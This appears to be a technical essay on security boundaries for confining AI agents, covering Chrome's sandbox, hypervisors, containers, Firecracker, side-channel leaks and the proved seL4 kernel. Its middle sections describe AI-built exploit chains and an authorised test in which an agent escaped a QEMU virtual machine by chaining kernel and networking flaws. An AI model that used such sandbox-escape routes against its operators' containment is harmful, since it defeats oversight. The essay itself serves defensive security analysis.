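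Chromium's *Chrome Vulnerability Reward Program (VRP) News and FAQ* lists April 4, 2024 as the date Google began paying for reports of V8 Sandbox bypasses. By then, the sandbox had been on by default on most platforms for about two years. V8's developers called the version in Chrome 123 a sort of "beta" release and said they still had issues to resolve before it became a strong security boundary. In 2026, attackers could still get past it, but they needed an extra flaw. In August, XBOW, a company that sells automated security testing, built an attack that used one flaw to control memory inside the sandbox and another to get out.

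### More than a thousand fixes in two releases

In early 2026, Google built an agent harness that used its Gemini model to search Chrome's code for security flaws. Google's *Stronger with every update* (2026) describes one flaw it found, a sandbox escape that had been in the code for more than 13 years. An attacker who controlled a rendering process could have used it to make the browser read the user's files, which Chromium's designers had set out to prevent in 2008. The flaw remained in the code throughout the work on Site Isolation and the V8 Sandbox, which addressed other attacks.

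Google then added more models to the harness, along with a knowledge base that included Chrome's earlier flaws. skybrian-links' *How we’re making Chrome and the web safer in the AI Era*, an entry on a link blog, quotes Google's total of 1,072 security fixes in Chrome 149 and 150, more than in the previous 23 major versions combined. The average per version rose more than elevenfold, from fewer than 47 to 536. According to Security Boulevard's *Google Patches 429 Chrome Vulnerabilities in Major Browser Update* (2026), the initial release of Chrome 149 in June contained 429 of the fixes, more than 100 of them for flaws Google rated critical or high.

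A count like this rises if the code gets worse or if people search it harder. Here the search clearly changed, because Chrome's code can't have become eleven times worse within a few months, and the 13-year-old flaw had been there all along. Google's own staff and tools also found serious flaws that might once have gone unnoticed until outsiders found them. Google's *Stable Channel Update for Desktop* (2026), the notes for a July release with 27 security fixes, credits Google with finding the first two critical flaws listed.

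Low exploit counts were never good evidence of a strong boundary either. In 2012, Google offered $60,000 for a full Chrome exploit because, according to the Chromium Blog (2012), the lack of exploits at earlier hacking contests had made it harder to learn and improve.

A better inspected boundary is not necessarily a sound one, because the number of flaws found does not reveal how many are left. Two independent searches of the same code can give an estimate. If one finds n₁ flaws, the other n₂, and m flaws are in both sets, the total is roughly

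N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m.

If Google finds 300 flaws and outside researchers find 200, with 60 in common, the estimated total is 300 × 200 / 60 = 1,000 flaws. The two groups have found 440 different flaws, so about 560 remain. If both groups use similar AI models and tend to find the same flaws, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low. Still, duplicate reports would be more informative about the state of Chrome's code than the number of fixes.

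### A full attack chain in six days

Chrome still had exploitable flaws after the fixes. On August 2, three days after Google's post, XBOW started to build its attack. *Zero to Calc in Six Days* (Dolan-Gavitt, 2026) reports that the company finished on August 7 and that Google paid it $250,000, the first full-chain reward under bounty rules from April 2026. A full chain combines several flaws so that an ordinary web page can run programs outside the browser's sandbox. XBOW needed three flaws, one each in V8, an image decoder and Chrome's crash handler.

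Both the V8 Sandbox and the outer sandbox around the rendering process failed. The outer sandbox relied on the crash handler, which runs outside it and was therefore part of the trusted code. According to XBOW's press release, which Taiwan's Central News Agency (中央社) carried as *XBOW因發現影響十億使用者的漏洞而獲獎* (2026), Google reproduced the attack and repaired the flaws without replacing either sandbox, and nobody had used the flaws against Chrome's users. The Hacker News' *Researchers Used a Public OpenAI Model to Build a $250,000 Chrome Full-Chain* (2026) also reports that Google has fixed all three flaws.

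One researcher spent six days and about $40,000 in computing, working with AI agents that used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Dolan-Gavitt estimates that before language models, a full chain would have taken four people six to nine months. That is 24 to 36 person-months, compared with about 0.2 for the researcher, or 120 to 180 times as much labor. The estimate comes from XBOW, which has a product to sell. XBOW had also practiced, and its first submission to Google took two months. Even if the true ratio is a tenth of the estimate, a full chain now takes 12 to 18 times less labor.

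XBOW's result came soon after Anthropic reported, earlier in 2026, that Claude had written a working exploit for a browser flaw, but only in a test environment without some of a modern browser's protections. Anthropic added that Claude was not yet writing full exploit chains. The two results aren't directly comparable, because XBOW used another company's model and had an expert involved throughout.

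Google's bounties changed over the same period. The $250,000 award matched one from 2025 for a single sandbox escape, described in Risky Bulletin's *Researcher scores $250,000 for Chrome bug*. In 2026, Google kept the top reward for a full chain but set the base reward for a memory-safety flaw at only $500. It also dropped some bonuses because it was receiving so many AI-generated reports, according to Security Affairs' *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Programs*. In October it partly reversed the cut by quadrupling the base rates for memory-safety flaws, according to Kovacs (2026) in *Google Partially Reverses Chrome Bug Bounty Cuts*. Google sets these prices to attract useful reports, so they are only a rough guide to how hard the flaws are to find. But they suggest that single flaws had become plentiful while Google still considered a working chain valuable.

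XBOW's result also changes how to estimate the protection that several layers provide. Multiplying their chances of failure makes sense for a single attempt that must get through every layer by luck. An attacker who searches each layer separately can keep every flaw until the others are ready, so the effort for each layer adds up instead of multiplying. If each of three layers takes two months to defeat, all three take six months, or two if the searches run in parallel. An extra sandbox still adds work, but it adds less as searching gets easier.

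### Attacks on Chrome's users

If the boundary were failing in practice, we would expect more attacks on users. On September 3, 2026, Google patched a flaw in V8, the sixth Chrome flaw that year that attackers had exploited before a fix was available (Constantin, 2026, *Google patches multiple Chrome bugs including a V8 flaw*). Attackers do not seem to have exploited most of the serious flaws before Google fixed them. ThaiCERT's *Google Releases Chrome 149 Update to Fix 18 Severe Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes a June update for 4 critical and 14 high-severity flaws, none of which Google had reported as exploited.

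Six known cases in eight months do not suggest that attacks grew along with the fixes. But the count includes only attacks that somebody noticed, and skilled attackers try not to be noticed. It also leaves out attacks that begin after a fix.

Those later attacks are a growing concern because Chrome is open source. HotHardware's *record ai bug fixes push google twice weekly chrome updates* explains that each repair becomes public right away, so attackers can study it before users have installed the update. AI models are good at this work. Infosecurity Magazine's *Mythos Outperforms GPT5.5 on Google Chrome Vulnerability Exploits, Says New Benchmark* reports a test on 41 known flaws in V8, in which Anthropic's Mythos model, with occasional hints from people, reached the highest level of exploitation on 21, while OpenAI's GPT-5.5 reached it on 2. Fixing a thousand flaws therefore also reveals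 them to anyone who can read the fixes quickly. Google has been testing two Chrome releases a week to shorten the time attackers have to use that information.

On this evidence, Chrome's current boundary is under strain but still adequate. Unlike Spectre, XBOW's attack did not refute an assumption of the design, and three repairs were enough to stop it. But there is now less reason to expect that attackers will rarely have flaws in several layers at once. Faster patching helps only if Google finds and distributes fixes faster than attackers can chain flaws together.

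To reduce the number of flaws over the longer term, Google is hardening Chrome's existing C++ code and moving the browser towards memory-safe languages such as Rust. This should remove many of the errors that let attackers corrupt memory, though not the ones in the machine code that V8 produces. It also won't remove mistakes in the browser's logic. SecurityWeek quotes Google as calling the sandbox escape that earned $250,000 in 2025 a "very complex logic bug", and most of the code-execution flaws that Barth and colleagues assigned to the browser kernel in 2008 came from improperly checked inputs.

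## Virtual machines and containers

When Java's maintainers withdrew the Security Manager, they told users to confine programs with containers or hypervisors instead. People who run AI agents now get similar advice. According to Cloud Native Now's *Containers Became the Unit of Speed*, containers are still ideal for packaging software, but small virtual machines are emerging as the stronger boundary for agents. Both boundaries are much older than agents, and their past failures show their weaknesses.

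### The promise of the hypervisor

A hypervisor runs on a real computer, called the host, and can run many virtual machines, called guests, at once. *Virtualisation security and the Intel privilege model* (Ormandy and Tinnes) traces the requirement that guests be isolated to Gerald Popek and Robert Goldberg. In 1974, they defined what a hypervisor must do and proved a condition under which a processor can support one.

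By their definition, programs must behave in a virtual machine essentially as they would on the real one, and most of their instructions must run directly on the processor. The hypervisor must also keep complete control of resources such as memory. Popek and Goldberg called an instruction sensitive if it could change a program's share of memory or the processor's mode, or if its result depended on them. An instruction is privileged if the processor stops any unprivileged program that tries to run it and hands control to supervising software. If S is the set of sensitive instructions and P the set of privileged ones, it is possible to build a hypervisor whenever

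S ⊆ P.

The guest then can't change anything that matters without involving the hypervisor. This resembles Anderson's requirement that no access bypass the reference monitor. Intel's Pentium processors did not meet the condition, because 18 of their sensitive instructions were not privileged. Hypervisors for PCs had to work around this until Intel and AMD introduced hardware support for virtual machines in 2005.

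Popek and Goldberg left input and output devices out of their model to keep it simple. They also allowed a program's timing to differ inside a virtual machine. Their proof therefore didn't cover devices or timing, and attackers later exploited both.

Engineers trusted hypervisors more than operating systems because a hypervisor can offer the guest much less to attack. Bonzini (2014), in *The security state of KVM*, considered it lucky that hypervisors are typically small. Wojtczuk (2014), in *Poacher Turned Gamekeeper*, knew of numerous escapes after eight years of breaking hypervisors, but still considered them the best available way to isolate malicious code. The main alternative was a sandbox enforced by the operating system, like Chrome's, which a flaw in the operating system's kernel can defeat. The Windows kernel accepted some 400 system calls, the requests that programs make to a kernel.

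### Emulated devices

An operating system in a virtual machine needs a disk, a network card and usually a screen, and a program on the host has to imitate them. On Linux, a part of the kernel called KVM handles the processor and memory, and a separate program, often QEMU, imitates the devices. Amazon Science's *How AWS’s Firecracker virtual machines work* (2020) puts QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code, twice the size of Chromium's trusted browser kernel in 2008. The imitation devices read commands from the guest operating system, which is the same dangerous job that a browser's image decoder does, and they run outside the virtual machine.

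Tavis Ormandy tested several virtualization products in 2007, partly by sending random input to their emulated hardware, and found flaws that could let a guest attack its host. Normal use seldom reveals such flaws because a guest's drivers send mostly sensible commands. Every operating system that runs on the virtual processor tests it far more thoroughly, but Ormandy and Tinnes later presented exploitable flaws there too. Soon afterwards the 2007 study, natronicus (2007) cited it in *Metasploit Exploitation of VM Hosts*, a message to the mailing list of Metasploit, a toolkit for testing attacks, and asked whether the toolkit might one day cover this area.

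The best-known example, from 2015, is a flaw in QEMU's virtual floppy disk controller. CrowdStrike's *VENOM Vulnerability Details* (2015) describes how it might let malicious code in a guest run code on the host. The flaw was a buffer overflow, in which a program writes more data than the memory set aside for it can hold. According to Infosec Institute's *VENOM Vulnerability Opens Millions of Virtual Machines to Attack*, it dated from 2004, when QEMU's developers added the controller. Few people still needed a floppy drive by 2015, but the controller's code was still part of the boundary between guest and host.

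CrowdStrike's researcher worked with the affected companies so they could release patches by the day the flaw became public. The patches did not change the design, but some hosts had a second boundary. Ubuntu's *VENOM* (2015) explains that its usual setup ran QEMU under a special user account and restricted what the QEMU process could access. An attacker who took over QEMU would still have had to get past those restrictions.

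Perez-Botero, Szefer and Lee (2013) proposed classifying hypervisor flaws by where the attacker is, which hypervisor function the attack exploits, and what it targets. In those terms, the VENOM flaw let a guest attack a host process through device emulation. Henderson used an automatic testing tool to look for more flaws of this kind in *Selective Dynamic Analysis of Virtualized Whole-System Guest Environments*. The tool found bugs in 6 of the 18 QEMU devices tested, and over 80 percent of the crashes and hangs occurred within the first day.

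### Containers and the shared kernel

Programs in a container run directly on the host's kernel, and the kernel limits which files and processes they can see and how much memory and processor time they can use. Containers became popular because they let developers package a program with everything it needs and start it quickly on almost any machine.

They also save memory. The Morning Paper's *Firecracker* (2020), a summary of a research paper from Amazon, gives the numbers for Amazon's Lambda service, which runs short programs called functions for many customers. A server with 1 TB of memory has room for about 8,000 functions of 128 MB each. A virtual machine made with QEMU needs about 131 MB on top of what its function uses, so the overhead for 8,000 of them would be

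8,000 × 131 MB ≈ 1 TB,

or the server's entire memory. Amazon at first compromised by giving each customer separate virtual machines and using containers inside them to separate that customer's functions.

Other operators run strangers' code in plain containers. When Google released an alternative, Lacasse (2018) warned in *Open-sourcing gVisor, a sandboxed container runtime* that traditional Linux containers "are not sandboxes". A program in a container can send system calls straight to the host kernel, and a flaw in how the kernel handles one of them may let the program escape. An administrator can block calls the program doesn't need, but it is hard to know in advance which ones it does need, and blocking doesn't help if the flaw is in one of those.

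This is even harder with an AI agent, because the agent may install and run software that nobody anticipated. A short allowlist of system calls would break much of its work, but allowing more calls leaves more of the kernel open to attack.

### A second kernel in user space

Google's alternative, gVisor, puts another kernel, called the Sentry, between the program and the host. The Sentry intercepts the program's system calls and handles them itself, while running as an ordinary process with few privileges. A separate process, the Gofer, gives the program access to files. An attacker who takes over the Sentry still has to get past the limits on its process to reach the rest of the host.

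Google's engineers wrote the Sentry in Go, a memory-safe language. The design makes each system call slower. The first public version supported about 200 system calls, so some programs would not run in it. Anthropic later chose gVisor for part of its own control layer.

gVisor's designers did not assume that the host kernel would stop having flaws. They reduced the amount of it that untrusted code could reach. But the Sentry must imitate enough of Linux for ordinary programs to work, so it grows as its developers support more of them, and every addition is new code that handles hostile requests.

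### Firecracker's smaller virtual machine

Amazon wanted the isolation of a virtual machine with little more overhead than a container. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020) describes the program Amazon built to replace QEMU for this purpose. Firecracker also relies on KVM in the Linux kernel, but it emulates only a few devices. Amazon's engineers left out USB, displays and sound because cloud functions don't need them.

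In 2020, Firecracker had about 50,000 lines of code, some 96 percent fewer than QEMU, and was written in Rust, a memory-safe language. Its virtual machines started in about 100 milliseconds, or 150 including the time to process the request. Each needed about 3 MB of extra memory, so 8,000 would need 24 GB, about 2 percent of the server's memory. Its main weakness was disk access, which was limited to around 13,000 operations per second on hardware capable of over 340,000.

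Before a guest starts, a program called the jailer puts the Firecracker process into a restrictive sandbox. A guest that exploits a flaw in Firecracker would still be confined to that sandbox. The sandbox works well against flaws in Firecracker, but it and KVM both depend on the host's Linux kernel, so a kernel flaw might defeat both.

*Seven Years of Firecracker* (Brooker, 2025), written by one of Firecracker's designers, explains how virtual machines help with compatibility. A guest can use every feature of its own kernel without weakening the boundary around it, so the operator does not have to give up features for security. Amazon now gives each session with an AI agent its own small virtual machine and destroys the machine when the session ends, after at most eight hours, so an agent can't leave anything in the machine for the next session. OpenAI also moved to small virtual machines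 after its incidents in 2026.

Firecracker has grown too, though far less than QEMU. *Putting a Padlock on Lambda* (2023) describes an experimental version with a virtual security chip, which added 1,257 lines of code for a total of 61,697. Without the chip, Firecracker had about 60,400 lines, a fifth more than in 2020. Most of the risk added by the chip came from the separate program on the host that emulates it. A guest that took control of that program would have escaped from its virtual machine, however carefully Amazon had written Firecracker.

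### What the sandbox products expose

Andronchik and Lokhmakov (2026), in *AI Code Sandboxes*, compared five products that run agents' code, all with their default settings. They counted the different system calls each product made to the host kernel during the same data-processing job. They also selected 14 kernel functions and similar features that attackers had exploited before, and counted how many of these the code in each sandbox could reach.

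| Isolation software | Type | Different calls to the host kernel | Risky features within reach |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| runc | Container | 62 | 11 of 14 |
| gVisor | Second kernel | 41 | 5 of 14 |
| libkrun | Small virtual machine | 25 | 11 of 14 |
| Firecracker | Small virtual machine | 13 | 7 of 14 |
| Cloud Hypervisor | Small virtual machine | 8 | 12 of 14 |

The container made the most kinds of call, as expected, but the rest rank differently on the two measures. Cloud Hypervisor made the fewest kinds of call but left the largest number of risky features within reach, partly because the product that used it gave guests access to an interface for creating more virtual machines. An operator who chose it only because it was a virtual machine might not know that these features were exposed.

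An attacker who can reach a feature cannot necessarily exploit it. In a virtual machine, the feature may belong to the guest's kernel, and an attacker who breaks that kernel is still inside the virtual machine. Andronchik and Lokhmakov therefore do not combine their measures into one ranking. They also exclude attacks that use unpublished flaws and leaks through the processor, both of which matter for a very capable agent.

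### Leaks through the processor

Guest virtual machines on the same server usually share its processors, however small the hypervisor is. Some attacks related to Spectre, which made Chrome's shared rendering process untenable, can cross the boundary between a guest and its host.

In August 2018, researchers disclosed Foreshadow, a flaw in many Intel processors. It let code in a virtual machine read data from the fastest cache of the processor core it was using, even if the data belonged to the hypervisor or another guest. This was possible because the processor briefly worked with the data before enforcing its access checks. Hypervisor developers began emptying this cache before letting a guest run. That wasn't enough where a core ran two tasks at once, because both tasks used the cache at the same time. Operators had to keep mutually untrusted guests off the same core, or run only one task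 per core at a time and lose some computing capacity. Intel removed the cause only in later processors.

VMScape, an attack that researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed in 2025, exploited sharing in the branch predictor, the part of the processor whose guesses Spectre attacks exploit. Processor makers had already extended the isolation between guests and hosts to the predictor, but incompletely, according to the researchers' abstract (reproduced in Semiconductor Engineering's *New Spectre Branch Target Injection, Spectre-BTI, Attack Primitives On CPUs (ETH Zurich)*). A guest could still influence the processor's guesses for a program on the host, such as QEMU. The Linux kernel documentation's *VMSCAPE* lists AMD's Zen processors and several generations of Intel processors as affected.

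Linux Adictos' *VMScape Spectre-BTI* reports that the attack read QEMU's memory at 32 bytes per second. Copying one megabyte at that rate would take more than eight hours. But many encryption keys are only 32 bytes long, so an attacker who knew where one was stored could read it in about a second.

Linux developers added a step that clears the predictor after a guest runs and before the host program continues. This step typically slows work by about 1 percent, and TechRadar's *New Spectre-based CPU vulnerability allows guests to steal sensitive data* reports that the researchers measured a negligible slowdown. Intel's *More Information on VMSCAPE* describes different measures for different processor families, because clearing the predictor always works but is not always the fastest remedy.

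Both leaks were caused by the processor, so no hypervisor patch could remove the cause. Software could only clear or separate what the guests shared, and its developers had to know about the sharing first. The 1974 definition had allowed the small timing differences that such attacks measure.

Operators also share data deliberately to save memory. Amazon starts many database virtual machines from one saved copy, and the machines share each memory page until one of them writes to it and gets its own version. *Isolation Failure From Shared Storage* (2026) examines leaks through the page cache, where the host keeps recently used parts of files in memory. gVisor adds a second kernel that checks a program's system calls, but it doesn't necessarily give each container a private copy of the host's files, so containers may still share them.

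### An agent against an ordinary virtual machine

Prizes for escapes give a rough idea of how hard the escapes were for people. Google's kvmCTF program, which opened in 2024, offered $250,000 for a full escape from a KVM virtual machine, the same amount XBOW later received for its Chrome attack. At the Pwn2Own hacking contest in May 2025, a researcher from STAR Labs won $150,000 for the first successful attack on VMware's ESXi hypervisor at the contest. Contest results leave out attacks by criminals and spies. In March 2025, VMware's owner, Broadcom, fixed three flaws that attackers were already using and that together could let them escape from a virtual machine to its host.

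In August 2026, an AI agent escaped from a virtual machine in hours. Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026) describes the test. A security engineer gave an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber a KVM/QEMU virtual machine on the engineer's own computer and told it to get out and read a file on the host. Trail of Bits counts three escapes, each from a better-maintained setup than the last.

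At the start, the host's kernel lacked the fix for a flaw made public a few weeks earlier. No attack on it had been published, so the agent wrote one. The attack crashed the host but didn't read the file, so it hardly counts as an escape. The engineer then installed every update available for the host's version of Linux, Debian 12. This time the agent did escape, through software that connects virtual machines to a network. Debian had not yet included the fix for one known flaw, and the software's own developers had fixed another without recognizing it as a security problem.

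Finally, the engineer built the newest QEMU and networking code from source and left out features the virtual machine did not need. The agent escaped again after about 12 hours. It combined three previously unknown flaws with one that the kernel's developers had fixed but Debian had not. Trail of Bits reported the flaws that had no fix yet. The engineer gave the agent little guidance and mostly restarted the computer when it froze.

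The setup favored the agent in some ways. The agent controlled the virtual machine from outside, so it could continue after a crash, and it could look up code and research papers. The engineer had also turned off the host's defenses against processor leaks, although the agent's attempt to use such leaks was too unreliable to succeed. Trail of Bits has a stake in the subject, since it was working with OpenAI on a project to find and fix flaws in open-source software.

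Schneier on Security's *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent* (2026) drew objections from readers. One doubted that the agent would have had much success without outside research. That is plausible for the attacks on published flaws but less convincing for the last escape, because the agent found most of the flaws it used there by analyzing source code, which an operator might well leave accessible to a coding agent. Another reader argued that virtual machines "are not and never were sandboxes" and that people had misused them. This fits the history of QEMU, which has to imitate many kinds of computer, but the ordinary virtual machine had become the generally accepted place to put an agent.

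An agent with these skills has nearly outgrown QEMU's usual virtual machine as a boundary. Two rounds of repairs closed the known holes but did not restore the boundary's effectiveness. People could accept its enormous amount of trusted code because experts took a long time to search it, but it is no longer safe to assume that a search will take that long.

The engineer also ran the agent against Firecracker. The agent froze the host by exploiting kernel flaws that the kernel's developers had already fixed, but it didn't escape. Trail of Bits concludes that Firecracker is a substantially harder target and that the agent might have succeeded with more time. One failed attempt is weak evidence that Firecracker can resist the agent, since even an agent that escaped in half its attempts would have an even chance of failing the first. The freezes show that a guest could still do damage through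 the kernel that Firecracker shares with QEMU.

Trail of Bits recommends limiting an agent's run time and privileges, giving it a fresh environment for each run, and using logging and active monitoring. Amazon's eight-hour sessions already do some of this, but eight hours is not much less than the twelve the agent needed against QEMU.

### Does isolation software harden with age?

Years of wide use are good evidence about the security of the parts of isolation software that people use, and attackers can target the other parts. Maintainers have repaired many flaws, and running operating systems in millions of virtual machines has tested the virtual processor thoroughly. But the flaw behind VENOM survived for eleven years in code that few people used. According to a reader of Schneier on Security, the QEMU maintainer Paolo Bonzini said that one feature the agent exploited was "only needed for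 Windows XP/2003" and should be retired.

Age also brings new code. Suppose developers accidentally add a new exploitable flaws to a program each year, and people find and repair a fraction r of those present. The number of flaws settles where additions equal repairs, at

N = a / r.

If a program gains 10 new flaws a year and its maintainers repair one fifth of its existing flaws each year, the total levels off at 50. If AI tools let the maintainers repair half each year, it levels off at 20. More searching makes the program safer in the long run, provided that the maintainers find the flaws before attackers do. A smaller program with fewer new features gains fewer flaws each year, which may matter more than its age. Firecracker is much younger than QEMU but resisted attack better in the one test that compared them.

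The repairs must also reach the machines that run agents. Andronchik and Lokhmakov found that developers of isolation software who were warned of a flaw in advance usually had a fix ready on the day it became public. Products built on that software could be far behind. The developers of one product had not updated its version of Firecracker in 399 days, and those of another had last updated Cloud Hypervisor in February 2025, more than 15 months before the study. After three flaws in runc were fixed in November 2025, Ubuntu decided that adapting the fixes to its older version would be too intrusive. The Trail of Bits engineer had chosen Debian 12 because it was old and changed slowly, but now assumes that such a system is vulnerable unless it gets the original developers' fixes immediately.

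New software with no published flaws is not necessarily safer. Libkrun, a small piece of virtual machine software, had none, but its developers had no automated testing of the kind that finds flaws, and Andronchik and Lokhmakov knew of no academic study of it. They left it out of their ranking of security records because it had been examined too little for the lack of published flaws to be good evidence of its security.

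## seL4, a kernel with a proof

seL4, an operating system kernel that researchers in Australia proved correct in 2009, is the strongest case for a boundary that could stay fixed while the agents inside it improve. The proof covers every program that might run inside the boundary, including programs nobody has written yet. That makes it stronger evidence than a boundary's record against past attackers, which is a weak guide to how the boundary will hold up against a much better attacker.

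### A kernel small enough to prove

A kernel runs with full privileges, so a mistake anywhere in it can undermine the whole system. The Linux kernel contains file systems, network code and drivers for many kinds of devices. A microkernel leaves nearly all of this out. It shares the processor and memory among programs and passes messages between them, while file systems and device drivers run as ordinary programs.

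Programs on seL4 access objects, such as regions of memory or message channels, through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object, stored by the kernel together with the operations its holder may perform on that object. A program can't use an object without a capability for it. Java's designers had to put a check before every sensitive operation and could miss one, whereas a program on seL4 starts with only the access granted by the capabilities it receives.

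The kernel has 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly. That is less than a fifth the size of Firecracker in 2020, and Firecracker also depends on the Linux kernel.

### From specification to C code

Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe the kernel at three levels. An abstract specification defines what each system call does. An executable specification, which they generated from a prototype, adds the data structures and algorithms. The C code is the third level. If B(X) is the set of behaviors that level X allows, they proved that

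B(C code) ⊆ B(executable specification) ⊆ B(abstract specification).

The C code therefore never does anything that the abstract specification rules out. This relation, called refinement, saves a lot of later work because researchers can answer many questions about the kernel's security by analyzing the abstract specification, which is a third the size of the C code and much simpler.

The kernel therefore cannot crash or enter an infinite loop, and no program can subvert it with a malformed request or a buffer overflow like the one behind VENOM. These guarantees depend on assumptions, such as correct hardware.

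The researchers wrote the proof with Isabelle/HOL, a program that checks every step. Most of the work went into more than 150 invariants, which are statements that stay true whatever the kernel does. One is that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type. Every kernel operation must preserve every invariant, so a proof about one feature usually involves the others.

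The proof was 200,000 lines long and took about 20 person-years, including 9 spent on tools and libraries. The total was about nine times the 2.2 person-years spent designing and writing the kernel. Klein and colleagues thought proving a similar kernel would take about 6 person-years.

Student projects and a port to another processor had uncovered 16 defects in seL4's C code before the main verification work began. Verification uncovered another 144. Many were typos or misreadings of the specification, but a good number could have crashed the kernel or opened a security hole. Ordinary use had found only a tenth of the known defects in a kernel of under 10,000 lines, which gives little reason for confidence in much larger kernels that have only been tested and used.

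### Integrity and confidentiality

A specification can be wrong too. Klein and colleagues accept a cynic's point that a proof like theirs only shows that the code has the same bugs as its specification. Later proofs answered part of this objection. In *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, Klein, Andronick and colleagues describe proofs that the kernel enforces access control and limits the flow of information between programs. They also proved that the kernel's binary code matches the C code, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

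The access-control proof covers integrity, which means that a program can't change anything it has no permission to change. Confidentiality is harder to define. Suppose one program, High, has a secret that another program, Low, should not learn. Let s and t be two starting states of the computer that differ only in High's secret, and let O(s) and O(t) be everything Low can observe when the computer runs from each. No information flows from High to Low if

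O(s) = O(t)

for every such pair. If Low sees exactly the same thing whatever the secret is, then no amount of cleverness will let it work out the secret.

Nothing in these theorems depends on how capable the confined program is. This is an enormous advantage over the boundaries of Chrome or QEMU.

### What the proofs assume

The 2009 proof assumed that the compiler, assembly code, boot code, cache management and hardware were correct. The later binary proof removed the need to trust the compiler. The boot code sets up the machine before the kernel's guarantees apply, so an error there could leave the kernel enforcing its rules from an incorrect initial state. According to the seL4 project's white paper, the security proofs apply to a correctly configured system, so someone still has to assign the right capabilities. The verification covered only a single processor core, and work on several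 cores was still unfinished in 2023.

The hardware assumption has the worst record. On a processor with a flaw like Foreshadow, a kernel can follow its specification and still leak data.

A more capable agent still can't defeat a valid proof, but it can look for places where the real machine differs from the one in the proof. It then has to search a short list of assumptions rather than thousands of lines of code, and some of those assumptions are about hardware whose inner workings the manufacturer keeps secret.

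### Timing channels and time protection

seL4's confidentiality proof covers storage channels, in which one program leaves information somewhere another can read it. It doesn't cover timing. According to *Can We Prove Time Protection?* (2019), the approach behind the seL4 verification has no concept of time, so it can't support any claim about timing channels.

A typical timing channel uses a cache. Low fills the cache with its own data and waits for High to run. Then it reads the data again and times each read. Slow reads show which of its data High has displaced, and a hostile program in High's position can encode a secret in the pattern.

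*Time Protection* (2018) argued that closing these channels is the operating system's job and presented a design for seL4. The kernel must either divide any hardware that two programs share or reset it when the processor switches between them. The kernel divides the larger caches by giving each program memory that maps to a different part of them. It resets the state inside the processor core at each switch. A reset takes longer when there is more to clear, which would itself leak information, so the kernel always waits for the longest time a reset could take. Each program also gets its own copy of the kernel, because the kernel's code leaves traces in the caches too.

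Tests showed that this closed most of the channels with little overhead, but the common x86 and Arm processors had no way to reset some of their predictors. Other researchers then added an instruction for a complete reset to an open-source RISC-V processor, which made the core 0.4 percent larger.

*Proving the Absence of Microarchitectural Timing Channels* (Buckley, Sison and colleagues, 2023) describes work towards a proof, using that processor. In one test, a hostile program signaled to another through the traces the kernel leaves in the cache. When the two programs shared a kernel, the channel carried 0.0096 bits per measurement, or about one bit per hundred measurements. Giving each program its own copy of the kernel reduced this to 0.0001 bits, which is indistinguishable from noise.

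The proof is difficult because nobody outside the manufacturer knows the exact order in which a modern processor accesses memory. Buckley and colleagues avoided the problem by tracking the set of all addresses a program might touch. As long as that set stays within the program's own share of the cache, no order of accesses can leak anything to another program. The formal work also exposed a mistake in the earlier design, which relied on loading some shared kernel data into the cache in advance to put it into a known state. This method turned out to be unreliable.

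The researchers proved that a kernel has time protection if it and the hardware meet certain requirements, but in 2023 they had not finished proving that seL4 meets them. They also assumed a single core and programs that never communicate. Even a permitted one-way message can leak information from the receiver back to the sender, because the time it takes to send depends on the receiver's state. Agents that use tools constantly send messages, so their operators most need a proof that covers communicating programs, which this one does not.

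### The HACMS trials

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tried seL4 on real vehicles in its High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems program (HACMS), which ran from 2012 to 2017. The vehicles included a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-size helicopter that can fly itself. Engineers put seL4 on the helicopter's mission computer to isolate its components from one another. Less trusted software, such as the camera's, ran on Linux in a virtual machine on top of seL4.

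In 2015, DARPA gave a red team (friendly attackers who test a system) access to the part of the helicopter's computer that ran the camera. The team had six weeks to break into the rest of the system from there, but failed. In a 2017 flight test, attacks came through the camera software and an infected USB stick while the helicopter was in the air. They compromised some subsystems, but the helicopter continued to fly safely.

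The 2015 trial is a good test for the question about agents because the attackers started inside the boundary. It also tested things the proof doesn't cover, including whether the engineers had configured the system correctly. But the attackers were one team of people with six weeks, and an AI agent may search much faster, as the escapes from QEMU showed. The engineers had also rewritten some of the flight software with tools that prevent memory errors, so the result wasn't due to seL4 alone. The trial is decent evidence that people can build a working system around a proved kernel. The proof is the main reason to think such a system would also hold against a far better attacker.

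### Proofs written by AI

As long as the proof's assumptions hold, a proved kernel doesn't need the patches for coding errors that other boundaries depend on. But if the kernel is revised, it has to be proved correct again. When Klein and colleagues added a feature that changed less than 5 percent of the code, this took about a person-year, or 17 percent of the original proof effort. That much work gives the owners of a proved kernel a strong reason to leave it alone, even when the programs around it change.

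AI is quickly reducing the work needed to verify a kernel. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) used agents running Claude Code to prove the correctness of xv6, a small Unix-like teaching kernel. The kernel has 6,657 lines of C and assembly code, and the proof has about 1.6 million lines. The project took 102 days, including building the framework. If both researchers worked on it every day, that is about 0.6 person-years, compared with 20 for seL4.

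The xv6 and seL4 proofs cover different things. The xv6 proof includes the boot code, several processor cores and a file system, and it applies to the compiled kernel, so it doesn't rely on the compiler being correct. It shows that no user program can corrupt the kernel's memory, but unlike seL4's confidentiality proof, it doesn't show that one program can't leak data to another. The agents worked from a detailed plan by Kaashoek and Zeldovich, whose instructions to them were about three times as long as their paper.

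Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries. The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a program many unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. Claude proved that the test programs would never crash, misuse memory or fail an internal check on any input under 64 MB. The number of such inputs has more than 150 million digits, so testing could cover only a negligible fraction of them.

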